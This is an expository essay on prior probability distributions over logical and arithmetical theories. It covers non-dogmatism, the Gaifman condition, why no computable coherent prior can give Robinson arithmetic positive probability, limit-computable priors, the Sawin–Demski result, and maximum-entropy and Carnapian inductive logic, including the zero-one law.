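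*Logical Induction* calls the requirement for theories uniform non-dogmatism. If a program prints axioms α₁, α₂, α₃, ... that are jointly consistent, the probability of α₁ ∧ ... ∧ αₙ must tend to a positive limit as n grows. The paper credits Abram Demski (2012) with the first formal statement its authors know of, and says that earlier writers had implicitly assumed the requirement whenever they wanted beliefs that could deal accurately with arbitrary arithmetical claims.

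A theorem about learning by Gaifman and Snir gives another reason for this requirement. Suppose two people with different priors learn the same facts one after another, and these facts eventually distinguish between any two possible worlds. If neither person is dogmatic relative to the other, then with probability 1 their probabilities for all sentences come arbitrarily close together. For arbitrary priors, the two people must agree about which sentences have probability 0, and also about which sequences of longer and longer conjunctions have probabilities that tend to 0.

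Although Gaifman and Snir hold arithmetic fixed, the proof uses only general measure theory, so it also applies to complete theories. For example, the two priors at the end of the previous section, coin tosses alone and coin tosses with a tenth of the probability reserved for PA, both give every consistent sentence positive probability. But if the correct theory contains PA, two people who start with these different priors never come to agree about the next undecided induction axiom, however many axioms they learn.

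The theorem is a limited argument for non-dogmatism. Its probability of 1 is calculated from the priors themselves, and Gaifman and Snir describe the result as an "inner justification" that does not justify any particular prior. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long agreement will take.

We can satisfy both uniform non-dogmatism and the minimum of 2⁻ⁿ with one prior by using the probability r left over in the proof above. For each program that prints axioms consistent with the base theory, we choose a complete theory that contains all of those axioms. We give that theory a probability of r × 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the program's length in bits in a suitable binary code. We can distribute any remaining probability however we like. If the shortest program for PA has k bits, PA then has a probability of at least r × 2⁻ᵏ. This proves only that such a prior exists, because no program can tell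 in general which axioms are consistent.

Random processes can also favour theories with infinitely many axioms. The Demski prior draws random sentences, and a modified version draws random programs that print lists of sentences. According to *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, the modified version's key advance over the original is that it can give positive probability to certain computable infinite lists.

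### The Gaifman condition

Gaifman stated a condition of another kind in 1964, and Dana Scott and Peter Krauss later called it Gaifman's condition. For arithmetic, it requires that for every formula φ(x) with x as its only free variable,

P(∀x φ(x)) = the limit of P(φ(0) ∧ φ(1) ∧ ... ∧ φ(n)) as n grows.

Coherence guarantees only that the probability of ∀x φ(x) is at most the limit of the probabilities of the finite conjunctions φ(0) ∧ … ∧ φ(n), since ∀x φ(x) implies each of them. It can be lower than the limit, because a complete theory can contain φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, and also the sentence "some x does not have φ". The difference is the total probability of all such theories.

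Hutter and colleagues point out that the Gaifman condition does not follow from countable additivity, the standard axiom that lets us take limits of probabilities. By compactness, every coherent distribution corresponds to a countably additive measure, whether or not it satisfies the condition. Countable additivity determines the probability that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), ... are all true, but this can differ from the probability of ∀x φ(x).

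They illustrate the difference with a model that has only a successor function and a property B. The model contains the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, ... and a second chain of objects that runs endlessly in both directions, where the successor of each object is the next one in its chain. B holds of everything except one object in the second chain. The language has names only for 0, 1, 2, ..., so B(0), B(1), B(2), ... are all true even though ∀x B(x) is false. A prior that puts all its probability on this model gives each B(n) probability 1 and ∀x B(x) probability 0.

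The main argument for the Gaifman condition is that people should be able to learn general claims from their instances. Because ∀x φ(x) implies all its instances, its probability after the cases from 0 to n have turned out true is

P(∀x φ(x)) / P(φ(0) ∧ φ(1) ∧ ... ∧ φ(n)).

If the numerator is 0.3 and the denominator tends to 0.4, this probability never rises above 0.75, however many cases someone checks. It tends to 1 only if the numerator is positive and the denominator tends to it. Hutter and colleagues call a model "separating" if any two functions that the language can name and that differ in the model also differ on some argument that has a name. In particular, if a property fails for some object in a separating model, it fails for one with a name. They prove that a prior can confirm every general claim that has a separating model if and only if the prior satisfies the Gaifman condition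 and gives positive probability to every sentence that has a separating model.

This argument is convincing for claims such as "every raven is black" if the ravens are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. If someone could learn that every numbered raven is black and still think one might be white, they would have to allow for a raven without an ordinary number.

For arithmetic itself, the Gaifman condition is much too strong. If the base theory is Robinson arithmetic or any true extension of it, the only prior that satisfies the condition is the one that gives true arithmetic probability 1. The proof starts with sentences that have no quantifiers. Robinson arithmetic can settle these by calculation, so the true ones have probability 1 and the false ones have probability 0. Now suppose that every instance φ(n) has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false:

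- If ∀x φ(x) is true, all its instances have probability 1, and so do all the finite conjunctions. Their limit is 1, so ∀x φ(x) has probability 1.
- If ∀x φ(x) is false, some instance φ(k) has probability 0. Every conjunction that includes φ(k) then has probability 0, and so does ∀x φ(x).

The same holds for "there exists", because ∃x φ(x) is equivalent to ¬∀x ¬φ(x). When sentences with probability 0 or 1 are combined using connectives, the result also has probability 0 or 1. Adding quantifiers one at a time therefore gives every sentence of arithmetic a probability of 0 or 1. Gaifman and Snir, who make the condition part of their definition of a probability, accept this result because they want to represent only empirical uncertainty.

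The Gaifman condition also conflicts with non-dogmatism outside arithmetic. Hutter and colleagues consider a language with one name, a, and one property, p. The sentence "a has p, but something does not" is consistent, since there could be a second object without a name. But because a is the only name, the Gaifman condition requires that P(∀x p(x)) = P(p(a)). The sentence's probability is the difference between these two values, which is 0, so no prior for this language can satisfy the condition and give every consistent sentence positive probability. Hutter and colleagues keep the Gaifman condition and require positive probability only for sentences that have a separating model. For arithmetic, this means no longer requiring positive probability for ¬Con(PA), because if PA is consistent, no ordinary number codes a proof of a contradiction.

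Dropping the Gaifman condition also has a drawback. Suppose a prior over PA gives Con(PA) probability 0.6. PA proves each instance of Con(PA), so the instances already have probability 1, and conditioning on any number of them leaves Con(PA) at 0.6. People have worked with PA for a century without finding a contradiction, and a mathematician may feel that this record should count as evidence for Con(PA).

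One reply is that a coherent prior over PA already accounts for all such calculations, which are compatible with both Con(PA) and its negation. The Gaifman condition suits someone who treats the ordinary numbers as the only possible domain, but a weak prior is meant to leave open what the base theory leaves open, so it cannot satisfy the condition.

### Does a requirement apply to the prior or to the reasoner?

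Most of these requirements concern an ideal distribution, which already gives every theorem probability 1. But real reasoners know a program's code long before its output. MIRI's *New report*, which announced *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty* (2015) by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, uses this example to explain logical uncertainty. The report also proposed requirements for priors. A reader objected in a later online discussion to applying them to a prior on its own.

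One reader objected that an ideal prior can have properties that its computable approximation lacks. The reasoner's probabilities should also change as it spends more time computing, so they depend on the whole algorithm that assigns them, not only on the prior. The reader concluded that researchers should check whether the limit of that algorithm meets the requirements.

Soares agreed with this conclusion but still found requirements on priors useful as a "litmus test" for whether an idea was worth looking into. He expected researchers to develop the prior and its approximation together. He usually looked for a desirable limit with approximation in mind, and he accepted that others could start from the algorithm.

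*Logical Induction* gives an example that supports the reader's concern and shows that even a coherent limit is not enough. An algorithm could assign probability 1 both to the claim that a certain program outputs 0 on input 7 and to the claim that it outputs 1 on the same input, and correct this only after running the program. Its limit would be perfectly coherent, but its earlier probabilities were inconsistent in a way that anyone could have noticed without running the program.

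Failing a requirement in the limit is more informative than meeting it. If the ideal prior gives a consistent sentence probability 0, any algorithm that converges to this prior will give the sentence a probability approaching 0, even though the sentence can't be disproved. Soares's litmus test can therefore rule out a prior, but a prior that passes may still have no good approximation.

Non-dogmatism also means something slightly different for an algorithm that can revise its probabilities without conditioning. A person who updates only by conditioning must avoid probability 0 even in the initial prior. The algorithm may give a sentence probability 0 for a while and raise it later, so *Logical Induction* requires only that it not remain stuck at 0 or 1 on a sentence that nobody can prove or refute.

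## Can a computer calculate such a prior?

A distribution P is computable if some program, given a sentence φ and a number k, eventually outputs a fraction within 2⁻ᵏ of P(φ). There is no limit on the time or memory the program may use. Even so, no computable coherent distribution gives positive probability to Robinson arithmetic, let alone to PA.

### The central limit

The proof starts from the fact that the theorems and refutable sentences of Robinson arithmetic are computably inseparable. This means that no program that always halts can output 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence, whatever it outputs for undecided sentences.

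To see why, suppose that s is such a program. The proof of Gödel's theorem used sentences H(e), which express that program e outputs 1 on its own code, and a program d that looked up H(e) in a complete theory and output the opposite answer. Let d run s on H(e) instead and output the opposite of the result. Since s always halts, so does d. If d outputs 1 on its own code, then Robinson arithmetic proves H(d), so s outputs 1 for H(d) and d should have output 0. If d outputs 0, then Robinson arithmetic refutes H(d), so s outputs 0 for H(d) and d should have output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so s does not exist.

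Let P be a computable coherent distribution. The base theory can be as weak as pure logic. Let Q be the conjunction of the seven axioms of Robinson arithmetic, and suppose that P(Q) is positive. If φ is a theorem of Robinson arithmetic, then Q implies φ, so P(φ | Q) = 1. If φ is refutable, then P(φ | Q) = 0. Since P is computable, a program could calculate P(φ | Q) to within 1/4 and output 1 if the result is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. This program would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible, so P(Q) = 0.

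The argument needs P(Q) to be positive because conditioning on Q divides by it. If P(Q) is 0.01, for example, then P(φ ∧ Q) is 0.01 if φ is a theorem and 0 if φ is refutable, so calculating it to within 0.002 is enough to tell the two cases apart. If P(Q) is 0, then P(φ ∧ Q) is 0 in both cases, and more accuracy doesn't help to distinguish them.

PA implies Robinson arithmetic (Q), so every computable coherent distribution also gives PA probability 0. Because Q is a consistent sentence, none of these distributions is non-dogmatic. This is worse than the result for PA in some of the coin-tossing priors, where each induction axiom had positive probability and only the infinite list had probability 0. Q has just seven axioms, yet a person who starts from a computable prior and conditions on them one at a time will reach an axiom that has probability 0 given the earlier ones, and cannot condition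 on it.

### Computable distributions that do exist

If the base theory is pure logic, an easy example of a computable coherent distribution gives probability 1 to every sentence that is true in the structure with only one object, and 0 to the rest. All terms refer to that object, so every equation is true and the quantifiers make no difference. A program can calculate the probability of a sentence by deleting its quantifiers, replacing each equation with "true" and evaluating the result. For example, "0 is not a successor" is written ∀x ¬(S(x) = 0), where S is the successor function. This becomes "not true", so its probability is 0. The sentence 0 = S(0), which means that 0 equals 1, has probability 1.

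A less absurd example uses the real numbers, with S(x) interpreted as x + 1. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every sentence in this language about the real numbers, so we can again give the true sentences probability 1. This distribution gets every calculation with particular whole numbers right, including 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 3 ≠ 6, so a computable distribution can assign certainty to all such calculations. It also gives probability 1 to six of the seven axioms of Robinson arithmetic. The exception is "0 is not a successor", which is false here because S(−1) = 0. However, the distribution also gives probability 1 to some sentences that Robinson arithmetic refutes, such as "some x satisfies x + x = 1", because they are true of the real numbers.

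Both distributions give every sentence probability 0 or 1, so conditioning can't change them. An equal mixture of the two is still computable and allows some learning. It gives 0 = S(0) probability 1/2, and conditioning on the negation leaves only the real numbers.

These examples all rely on a complete theory that a program can decide. Mercier and colleagues use a construction that shows why this is unavoidable. Given a computable coherent distribution, a program can start at the root of the tree of complete theories and calculate the probabilities of the two children more and more accurately until it confirms that one is positive. It then moves to that child and repeats the process. The program always finds a positive child because the children's probabilities add up to their parent's, which is positive. The resulting path is a complete extension of the base theory, and the program can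 decide any sentence by following the path far enough. Conversely, if a program can decide some complete extension, assigning that extension probability 1 gives a computable coherent distribution. PA has no decidable complete extension, so it has no computable coherent distribution.

Mercier and colleagues also rule out a program that only produces lower bounds on the probability of each sentence, rising towards the correct value. A lower bound of 0.3 on P(¬φ) is also an upper bound of 0.7 on P(φ), so such a program would let us compute every probability to any desired precision.

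### Does randomness help?

A program could also toss coins as it runs and print a truth value for each sentence in turn. Coin tosses let a program do some things that no deterministic program can, such as print an uncomputable sequence of 1s and 0s. A program that prints the results of its tosses does this with probability 1, because only countably many sequences are computable.

*Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2014) cites a theorem of De Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro that if a randomised program prints a given infinite sequence with positive probability, an ordinary program can print it too. No ordinary program can print true arithmetic, so a randomised program has probability 0 of printing it. But PA has uncountably many complete extensions, and the theorem leaves open whether a randomised program could have a positive probability of printing one of them even if each has probability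 0.

Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972 that every randomised program has probability 0 of printing a complete extension of PA. This holds even for programs that often print contradictions or stop partway through the list, whereas a coherent distribution always gives contradictions probability 0.

The result follows from the inseparability argument. Suppose that a randomised program succeeded with positive probability. By Lebesgue's density theorem, there would be some finite series of initial tosses after which its probability of success was above 0.9. With those tosses fixed, an ordinary program can classify a sentence φ by simulating all possible continuations for longer and longer, adding up separately the probabilities of those that output "true" and those that output "false". It stops when one total exceeds 0.4 and gives that answer. It must eventually stop, because the two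 totals together rise above 0.9. If φ is a theorem of Robinson arithmetic, every successful run outputs "true", so the total for "false" stays below 0.1 and the program answers "true". For the same reason, it answers "false" if φ is refutable. The program would therefore separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

Bienvenu and Porter also show that the failure appears on finite lists of sentences. The probability that a randomised program assigns truth values to the first n sentences consistently with PA tends to 0 as n grows, and a program can calculate how large n has to be for this probability to fall below any given level.

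### Guesses that are right in the limit

We can avoid this problem by requiring only that the prior be limit-computable. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a distribution P approximable, meaning that some program takes a sentence φ and a stage n and outputs a guess M(n, φ), which tends to P(φ) as n grows.

Tossing coins down a list of sentences gives a limit-computable prior. At stage N, a program can follow the rule for these tosses but use only proofs of at most N symbols. The probability of the n-th sentence depends on at most 2ⁿ combinations of choices, so only finitely many questions about provability matter. Once N exceeds the length of the shortest proof for each question that has one, the program's output is exactly right and no longer changes.

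This prior is non-dogmatic, so a limit-computable prior can avoid the zeros that every computable coherent distribution has. A limit-computable prior can also give PA positive probability. For example, the earlier mixture that reserves a tenth of the probability for PA is limit-computable if that tenth comes from coin tosses over PA. A program can approximate the Demski prior in a similar way.

However, nobody can tell how good a guess is. Suppose the first sentence on the list is a theorem whose shortest proof has a million symbols. The program's guess is 1/2 at every stage up to 999,999, and 1 from stage 1,000,000 on. Before the change, nothing distinguishes this sentence from one that is really undecided and keeps the probability 1/2 forever.

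No program can guess the probabilities of a distribution that is coherent relative to PA and also calculate an error bound for each guess, with the bounds shrinking to 0. If one could, we could run it until the bound was small enough, and the distribution would be computable, but no distribution that is coherent relative to PA is computable.

Mercier and colleagues consider the lack of error bounds prohibitive: "For finite beings like us, a miss here is as good as a mile." They anticipate the reply that many statistical methods are also guaranteed to work only in the limit. Scientists trust those methods because they can estimate how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows, but no comparable estimate exists here. Conditioning neither solves this problem nor makes it worse. If P(ψ) is positive, the ratio of the guess for φ ∧ ψ to the guess for ψ tends to P(φ | ψ), so the conditional probabilities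 are limit-computable but still have no error bounds.

Their objection is convincing if we want to read off a probability and act on it. It is less convincing if we want to use a limit-computable prior as a standard for a program to approach. In that case, the program's guesses along the way must also meet some requirements, as later work on reasoners with limited time proposes.

### What the Gaifman condition costs

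The distribution based on the real numbers gets every calculation right but violates the Gaifman condition. It gives S(n) ≠ 0 probability 1 for each of n = 0, 1, 2, ..., but gives probability 0 to the claim that S(x) ≠ 0 for all x. The Gaifman condition excludes this distribution, but it also requires any prior that is certain of every true calculation to give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, as the previous section showed.

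A prior that gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one is not even limit-computable. Suppose that a program's guesses M(n, φ) tended to 1 for every true φ and to 0 for every false one as n grows. Then φ would be true exactly when M(n, φ) is above 1/2 for all n beyond some k. Arithmetic can express this condition because it can describe how programs run. For any formula F(x), a construction of Gödel's gives a sentence that Robinson arithmetic proves equivalent to F applied to the sentence's own code number. Applied to the negation of the condition, it gives a sentence L equivalent to "it is not the case that M(n, L) is above 1/2 for all n beyond some k". So L would be true exactly when L is not true, which is a contradiction.

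The same argument works for any other arithmetical description of the true sentences, which gives Tarski's theorem that truth in arithmetic cannot be defined in arithmetic. Taking limits of limits therefore does not help, and Mercier and colleagues conclude that no prior over PA satisfying the Gaifman condition is definable in arithmetic.

They also show that a framework can impose the Gaifman condition without including it as an axiom. Suppose that every possible world contains only objects with names, such as 0, 1, 2, and so on. Then "some x has property ψ" is true exactly when at least one of ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2), and so on is true. Countable additivity makes its probability the limit of the probabilities of the finite disjunctions, which is another form of the Gaifman condition. Removing the condition from the axioms therefore has no effect if the framework still allows only named objects.

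Gaifman and Snir knew that their probabilities could not be defined over the full language. They therefore count a prior as definable if arithmetic can define its values for quantifier-free empirical sentences, which determine all its other values. Mercier and colleagues object that such a definition covers almost none of the arithmetic that was supposed to make the language expressive enough for science.

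The prior of Hutter and colleagues has the same problem. The natural numbers are a separating model of Robinson arithmetic (Q), so the prior gives Q positive probability. Conditioned on Q, the prior gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1, by the Gaifman condition. If the prior were limit-computable, the conditioned prior would be too, but Tarski's theorem rules this out. *Logical Induction* also notes that this prior has no computable approximation, citing a result by Will Sawin and Abram Demski about a much weaker requirement than the Gaifman condition.

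### Believing every true universal claim

The weaker requirement concerns only Π₁ sentences, which have the form "every n passes a given check", where a program can carry out the check for any particular n. Con(PA) is one, because a program can check whether n codes a proof of a contradiction in PA. If a Π₁ sentence is true, Robinson arithmetic proves every instance, so the Gaifman condition would give the sentence probability 1. Someone who sees a universal claim pass every check might reasonably want to become certain of it in the limit, even without applying the condition to more complicated claims.

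A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every n there is an m such that n and m pass a given check". In the twin prime conjecture, for example, m must be a prime larger than n such that m + 2 is also prime. Checking any number of cases cannot refute a Π₂ sentence, because a suitable m might be larger than any we have tried.

Sawin and Demski wrote up their result in July 2013, and MIRI released it in December 2014 as *Computable probability distributions which converge on believing true Π₁ sentences will disbelieve true Π₂ sentences*. In the abstract, they consider an agent whose confidence in every true Π₁ sentence tends to 1 as it sees more examples. This requirement, together with "some plausible coherence properties", implies that some short true Π₂ sentences have arbitrarily low limiting probabilities.

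One way to prove a result of this kind is to use a sentence about its own probability. Let M(n, φ) be a program's guess at stage n, and suppose that the guesses tend to 1 for every true Π₁ sentence. Suppose also that if the guesses for σ tend to 1 and PA proves that σ and λ exclude each other, then the guesses for λ tend to 0. Let λ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the following Π₂ sentence:

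"For every k there is a stage n > k with M(n, λ) < 1/1000."

If λ were false, there would be some k after which every guess for λ was at least 1/1000. The claim that all guesses for λ after k are at least 1/1000 would then be a true Π₁ sentence, so the guesses for it would tend to 1. The claim is inconsistent with λ, so the guesses for λ would tend to 0. This is impossible if they stay at least 1/1000. Therefore λ is true, and the guesses for it fall below 1/1000 infinitely often. If they have a limit, it is at most 1/1000. The same argument works for any other positive threshold.

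We can go further if the guesses converge for every sentence and their limits form a coherent distribution P relative to PA. In that case, P cannot give probability 1 to every true Π₁ sentence in the first place. To show this, we first turn the guesses into verdicts. The verdict on φ starts as "no", changes to "yes" whenever the guess rises above 3/4, and changes back to "no" whenever the guess falls below 1/4. Guesses that converge can move between these levels only finitely often, so every verdict eventually stops changing. Now let ρ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "the verdict on ρ is 'no' at every stage after some k", and suppose that every true Π₁ sentence has probability 1:

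- If the verdict on ρ is "no" at every stage after some particular k, this fact is a true Π₁ sentence and has probability 1. It implies ρ, so ρ also has probability 1, and the final verdict should have been "yes".
- If the verdict is "yes" at every stage after some particular k, this fact also has probability 1. It contradicts ρ, so ρ has probability 0, and the final verdict should have been "no".

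Beliefs that meet Sawin and Demski's requirement must therefore either be incoherent in the limit or fail to converge on some sentences. Every limit-computable prior over PA assigns some true Π₁ sentence a probability below 1, even though PA proves each instance of that sentence.

This leaves only a partial remedy for the mathematician in the previous section, who gives Con(PA) probability 0.6 and cannot raise it by checking more proofs. The mathematician can add Con(PA), and any other Π₁ sentence that seems certain, to the base theory. But if the prior remains coherent and limit-computable, some true Π₁ sentence will always have probability below 1.

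## Does maximising entropy over models give a weak prior?

Maximising entropy over models produces a very strong prior. Many priors meet the requirements discussed so far, and a popular rule for choosing between probability distributions is to take the one with the highest entropy, because it is supposed to assume the least.

### Entropy and the case for maximising it

Suppose that exactly one of N possibilities is true, and that P gives them the probabilities p₁, ..., p_N. The entropy of P is

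H(P) = −(p₁ log p₁ + ... + p_N log p_N),

where 0 log 0 counts as 0. Claude Shannon introduced this measure in 1948. If the logarithms have base 2, the unit of entropy is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 has about 0.47 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. In the first section's toy example, the four complete theories had weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives about 1.85 bits. Equal weights would give 2 bits.

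Equal probabilities over N possibilities give the highest entropy, log N. To prove this, we use natural logarithms and the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1. The difference H(P) − ln N is the sum of pᵢ ln(1/(Npᵢ)) over the possibilities with positive probability. Each term is at most 1/N − pᵢ, and these bounds add up to at most 0. The difference is 0 only if every pᵢ is 1/N.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957 using the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what we know, because it is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information" (quoted in Williamson 2023, *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*). For example, if all we know about four outcomes is that the first has probability 0.1, the rule gives each of the others 0.3.

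Williamson adds an argument about losses. Suppose a person who gives probability p to the true possibility loses −log p. If all N possibilities get equal probability, the loss is log N whichever one is true. Any other distribution gives some possibility less than 1/N, so it risks a larger loss. Williamson derives the logarithm from five assumptions, one of which is that losses on independent questions add up. This is a good argument for someone who wants to guard against the worst case, but it gives no reason to think the possibilities are equally likely.

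Both arguments also need a list of possibilities to start from. Williamson accepts that the choice of list can look arbitrary. He proposes using the most detailed descriptions the language can express, because languages develop to represent the world efficiently and so carry some evidence about it.

### One predicate and n objects

In a language with one predicate U and names t₁, ..., tₙ for n objects, a full description states whether each object is U. There are 2ⁿ such descriptions, and the highest-entropy distribution gives each a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. "Everything is U" is true in only one of them, so its probability is also 2⁻ⁿ. If the domain is infinite and every object has a name, the Gaifman condition makes the probability of "everything is U" the limit of 2⁻ⁿ as n grows, which is 0.

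This distribution doesn't allow any learning about U from examples. The first k objects are all U with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and the first k + 1 with probability 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. After any run of U's, the next object is therefore still U with probability 1/2.

The distribution gives each object an even chance of being U, but it strongly constrains the proportion of U's among many objects. Among a hundred objects, the number of U's is between 40 and 60 with probability about 0.96. In an infinite domain, the proportion tends to 1/2 with probability 1. Someone who knows nothing about U has no reason to be certain of this.

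Karl Popper accepted that universal laws have probability 0. Mullins (2014) reconstructs two of his arguments in an undergraduate thesis, *Against Indifference*. The first is essentially the calculation above, since a law has to pass an unlimited number of independent tests, each with probability 1/2. The second is that infinitely many mutually exclusive laws fit any finite body of evidence, so if they are all equally probable, each has probability 0. Popper concluded that evidence can refute a law but never make it probable.

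Both arguments depend on equal probabilities. Mullins objects that ignorance gives no more reason to choose a uniform distribution than any other. Unequal weights also avoid Popper's second conclusion. For example, Hutter and colleagues use the weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, ..., which give each of infinitely many laws a positive probability.

### Equal probabilities for frequencies

One of Carnap's measures gives equal probability to each possible number of U's. Among n objects there can be from 0 to n U's, so each number gets probability 1/(n + 1), divided equally among the descriptions with that many U's. With ten objects, only one description makes all ten U, so it gets the full 1/11, or about 0.09. The 252 descriptions with exactly five U's share the same total, so each gets only about 0.0004.

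This measure does allow learning. The first k objects are all U with probability 1/(k + 1), so after k U's the next object is U with probability (k + 1)/(k + 2). This is 11/12 after ten U's and 1001/1002 after a thousand. However, 1/(n + 1) tends to 0, so "everything is U" has probability 0 in an infinite domain. After a thousand U's, the next thousand objects are all U with probability about 1/2, the next million with probability about 0.001, and all the remaining objects with probability 0.

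Carnap's measure also maximises entropy, but over the possible numbers of U's rather than over descriptions. With ten objects, there are eleven such numbers, and Carnap's measure has the maximum entropy over them, about 3.5 bits, compared with 2.7 for the distribution that is uniform over descriptions. Over the 1,024 descriptions, Carnap's measure has about 8.4 bits and the uniform distribution has 10. We therefore have to decide what counts as a possibility before we can use entropy to choose between the two distributions.

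Carnap later defined a whole family of measures with a parameter λ. If m of the first k objects are U, the next one is U with probability (m + λ/2)/(k + λ). This is as if we had already seen λ other objects, half of which were U. The measure above has λ = 2, and the uniform distribution over descriptions has λ = ∞:

| λ | Next object is U after ten U's | First ten objects are all U | Everything is U, in an infinite domain |
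|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0 |
| ∞ | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0 |

Every positive λ gives "everything is U" probability 0. If λ is finite, the probability of an exception after j U's is (λ/2)/(j + λ). This shrinks only as fast as 1/j, and the sum of 1/j is infinite, so an exception eventually occurs with probability 1. If λ = 0, and the first object is equally likely to be U or not, all the others match the first. "Everything is U" then has probability 1/2, but "some objects are U and some are not" has probability 0. So no value of λ gives a non-dogmatic prior. Williamson also complains that Carnap gave little guidance on which λ to use.

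In the 1960s, Jaakko Hintikka avoided these zeros by first dividing the probability according to which kinds of object exist. With one predicate U, there are three cases: only U's exist, only non-U's exist, or both do. In the simplest version, each case gets probability 1/3, so "everything is U" starts with a positive probability that evidence can raise. Three one-place predicates give eight kinds of object and 255 possible combinations of kinds, and each combination can still have positive probability.

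Relations such as "x is less than y" make this harder. An object's kind then depends on the objects it is related to, and their kinds depend on further objects. The number of kinds grows without limit as we describe them in more detail. Arithmetic needs relations or functions, so a method for one-place predicates is not enough.

### The zero-one law

If the language has relations, giving all structures equal probability causes a much bigger problem than giving "everything is U" probability zero. Yuri Glebskii and colleagues (1969) and Ronald Fagin (1976) independently proved the zero-one law for first-order languages with finitely many relation symbols and no names or function symbols. If we choose a structure with n objects uniformly at random, the probability that a given sentence is true in it tends to either 0 or 1 as n grows.

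Graphs are a convenient example. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges between some pairs of them. Choosing a graph on n vertices uniformly at random is the same as tossing a fair coin for each pair to decide whether it has an edge. A vertex is isolated if it has no edges, which has probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ for each vertex. The expected number of isolated vertices is therefore n · 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾, which is about 0.02 for n = 10 and 0.00004 for n = 20. The probability of "some vertex is isolated" is at most this expected number, so it tends to 0 as n grows.

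The proof for all sentences about graphs uses what logicians call extension axioms. For each k, the axiom states that, given any k vertices and any choice of some of them, another vertex has edges to exactly the chosen ones among the k. The proof has three steps:

- Each extension axiom becomes almost certain. For any particular choice, a further vertex is suitable with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so none of the n − k others is suitable with probability (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. There are at most (2n)ᵏ choices, and the probability of failure shrinks much faster than this number grows. For k = 2, the probability that the axiom fails is at most about 0.005 when n = 50 and 0.00000001 when n = 100.
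- The extension axioms together have only one countable model, apart from the labels of its vertices. Given two such models, we can match their vertices one at a time, alternating between the models. The next vertex in one model has a certain pattern of edges to the vertices already matched, and the axioms guarantee a vertex with the same pattern in the other.
- The axioms therefore settle every sentence φ. If they left φ open, φ would be true in one countable model and false in another, because every consistent theory in this language has a countable model. A proof of φ or ¬φ uses only finitely many of the axioms, and the probability that these are all true tends to 1. The probability of φ therefore tends to 1 or 0.

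A similar proof works for other relation symbols. The limiting probabilities are coherent, but they put all the weight on one complete theory. As a prior, the limit is no better than the Lindenbaum construction, because conditioning never changes it. A program can decide every sentence by searching for a proof from the extension axioms, so the limit is a computable coherent distribution. By the previous section's argument, it must give Robinson arithmetic probability 0.

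We can also see this directly by writing addition as a relation Sum(x, y, z). Robinson arithmetic requires exactly one z for each x and y. In a random structure with n objects, a given pair x, y has exactly one such z with probability n/2ⁿ. This is already about 0.01 for ten objects, and every other pair must also have exactly one such z.

Using function symbols instead of relations doesn't help. The zero-one law no longer applies, since a random function on n objects moves every object with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which tends to about 0.37. But Robinson arithmetic has no finite models. Its axioms require different objects to have different successors, so in a finite domain every object would be a successor, including 0, which another axiom rules out. Robinson arithmetic therefore has probability 0 for every n, and so also in the limit.

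Carnap's approach doesn't solve the problem either. With one predicate, U, it gives each possible number of U's the same probability, so descriptions that differ only in which objects are which count as one. We can do the same for graphs by counting unlabelled graphs, but this hardly changes the proportion that satisfy each sentence. A graph on ten vertices can be labelled in 10! = 3,628,800 different ways unless it has a symmetry, meaning a rearrangement of its vertices that leaves the edges the same. If no graph had a symmetry, the 2⁴⁵ labelled graphs would come from about 9.7 million unlabelled ones. The actual number is about 12 million. As the number of vertices grows, the proportion of unlabelled graphs with a symmetry tends to 0, so each sentence's probability has the same limit as before.

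Williamson gives a version of the law for an infinite domain where t₁, t₂, t₃, ... name the objects. The uniform distribution over descriptions still gives "t₁ is U" probability 1/2, but gives every sentence without names probability 0 or 1. Someone with this prior could learn about particular objects but never change their mind about a general claim.

### Premises as constraints

Williamson's reply to these zero probabilities is objective Bayesian inductive logic, which he developed with Jürgen Landes and Soroush Rafiee Rad. It uses premises to restrict the set of distributions before maximising entropy, so a person can accept a universal premise even if its probability would be 0 without the restriction.

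In Williamson's example, the premise is that "everything is U" has probability 0.7. The highest-entropy distribution that satisfies this premise gives 0.7 to everything being U and spreads the other 0.3 equally over all descriptions. The probability that t₁ is U is then 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. Conditioning cannot produce this result, because it cannot raise a probability of 0.

*Towards the entropy-limit conjecture* (Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson, 2021) gives a more complicated example with a second predicate V. The premise is equivalent to "either nothing is V, or t₁ is V and everything is U". Both alternatives have probability 0 under the uniform distribution, so we cannot condition on the premise, but we can count the descriptions of n objects that satisfy each alternative. If nothing is V, each object can be U or not, which gives 2ⁿ descriptions. If t₁ is V and everything is U, only the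 other n − 1 objects can be V or not, which gives 2ⁿ⁻¹. In the limit, the first alternative gets probability 2/3 and the second gets 1/3, so the premise raises the probability of "everything is U" from 0 to 1/3.

If the premises are certain and their conjunction has positive probability under the uniform distribution, maximising entropy gives the same result as conditioning. The two methods differ when the premises have probability 0 under that distribution.

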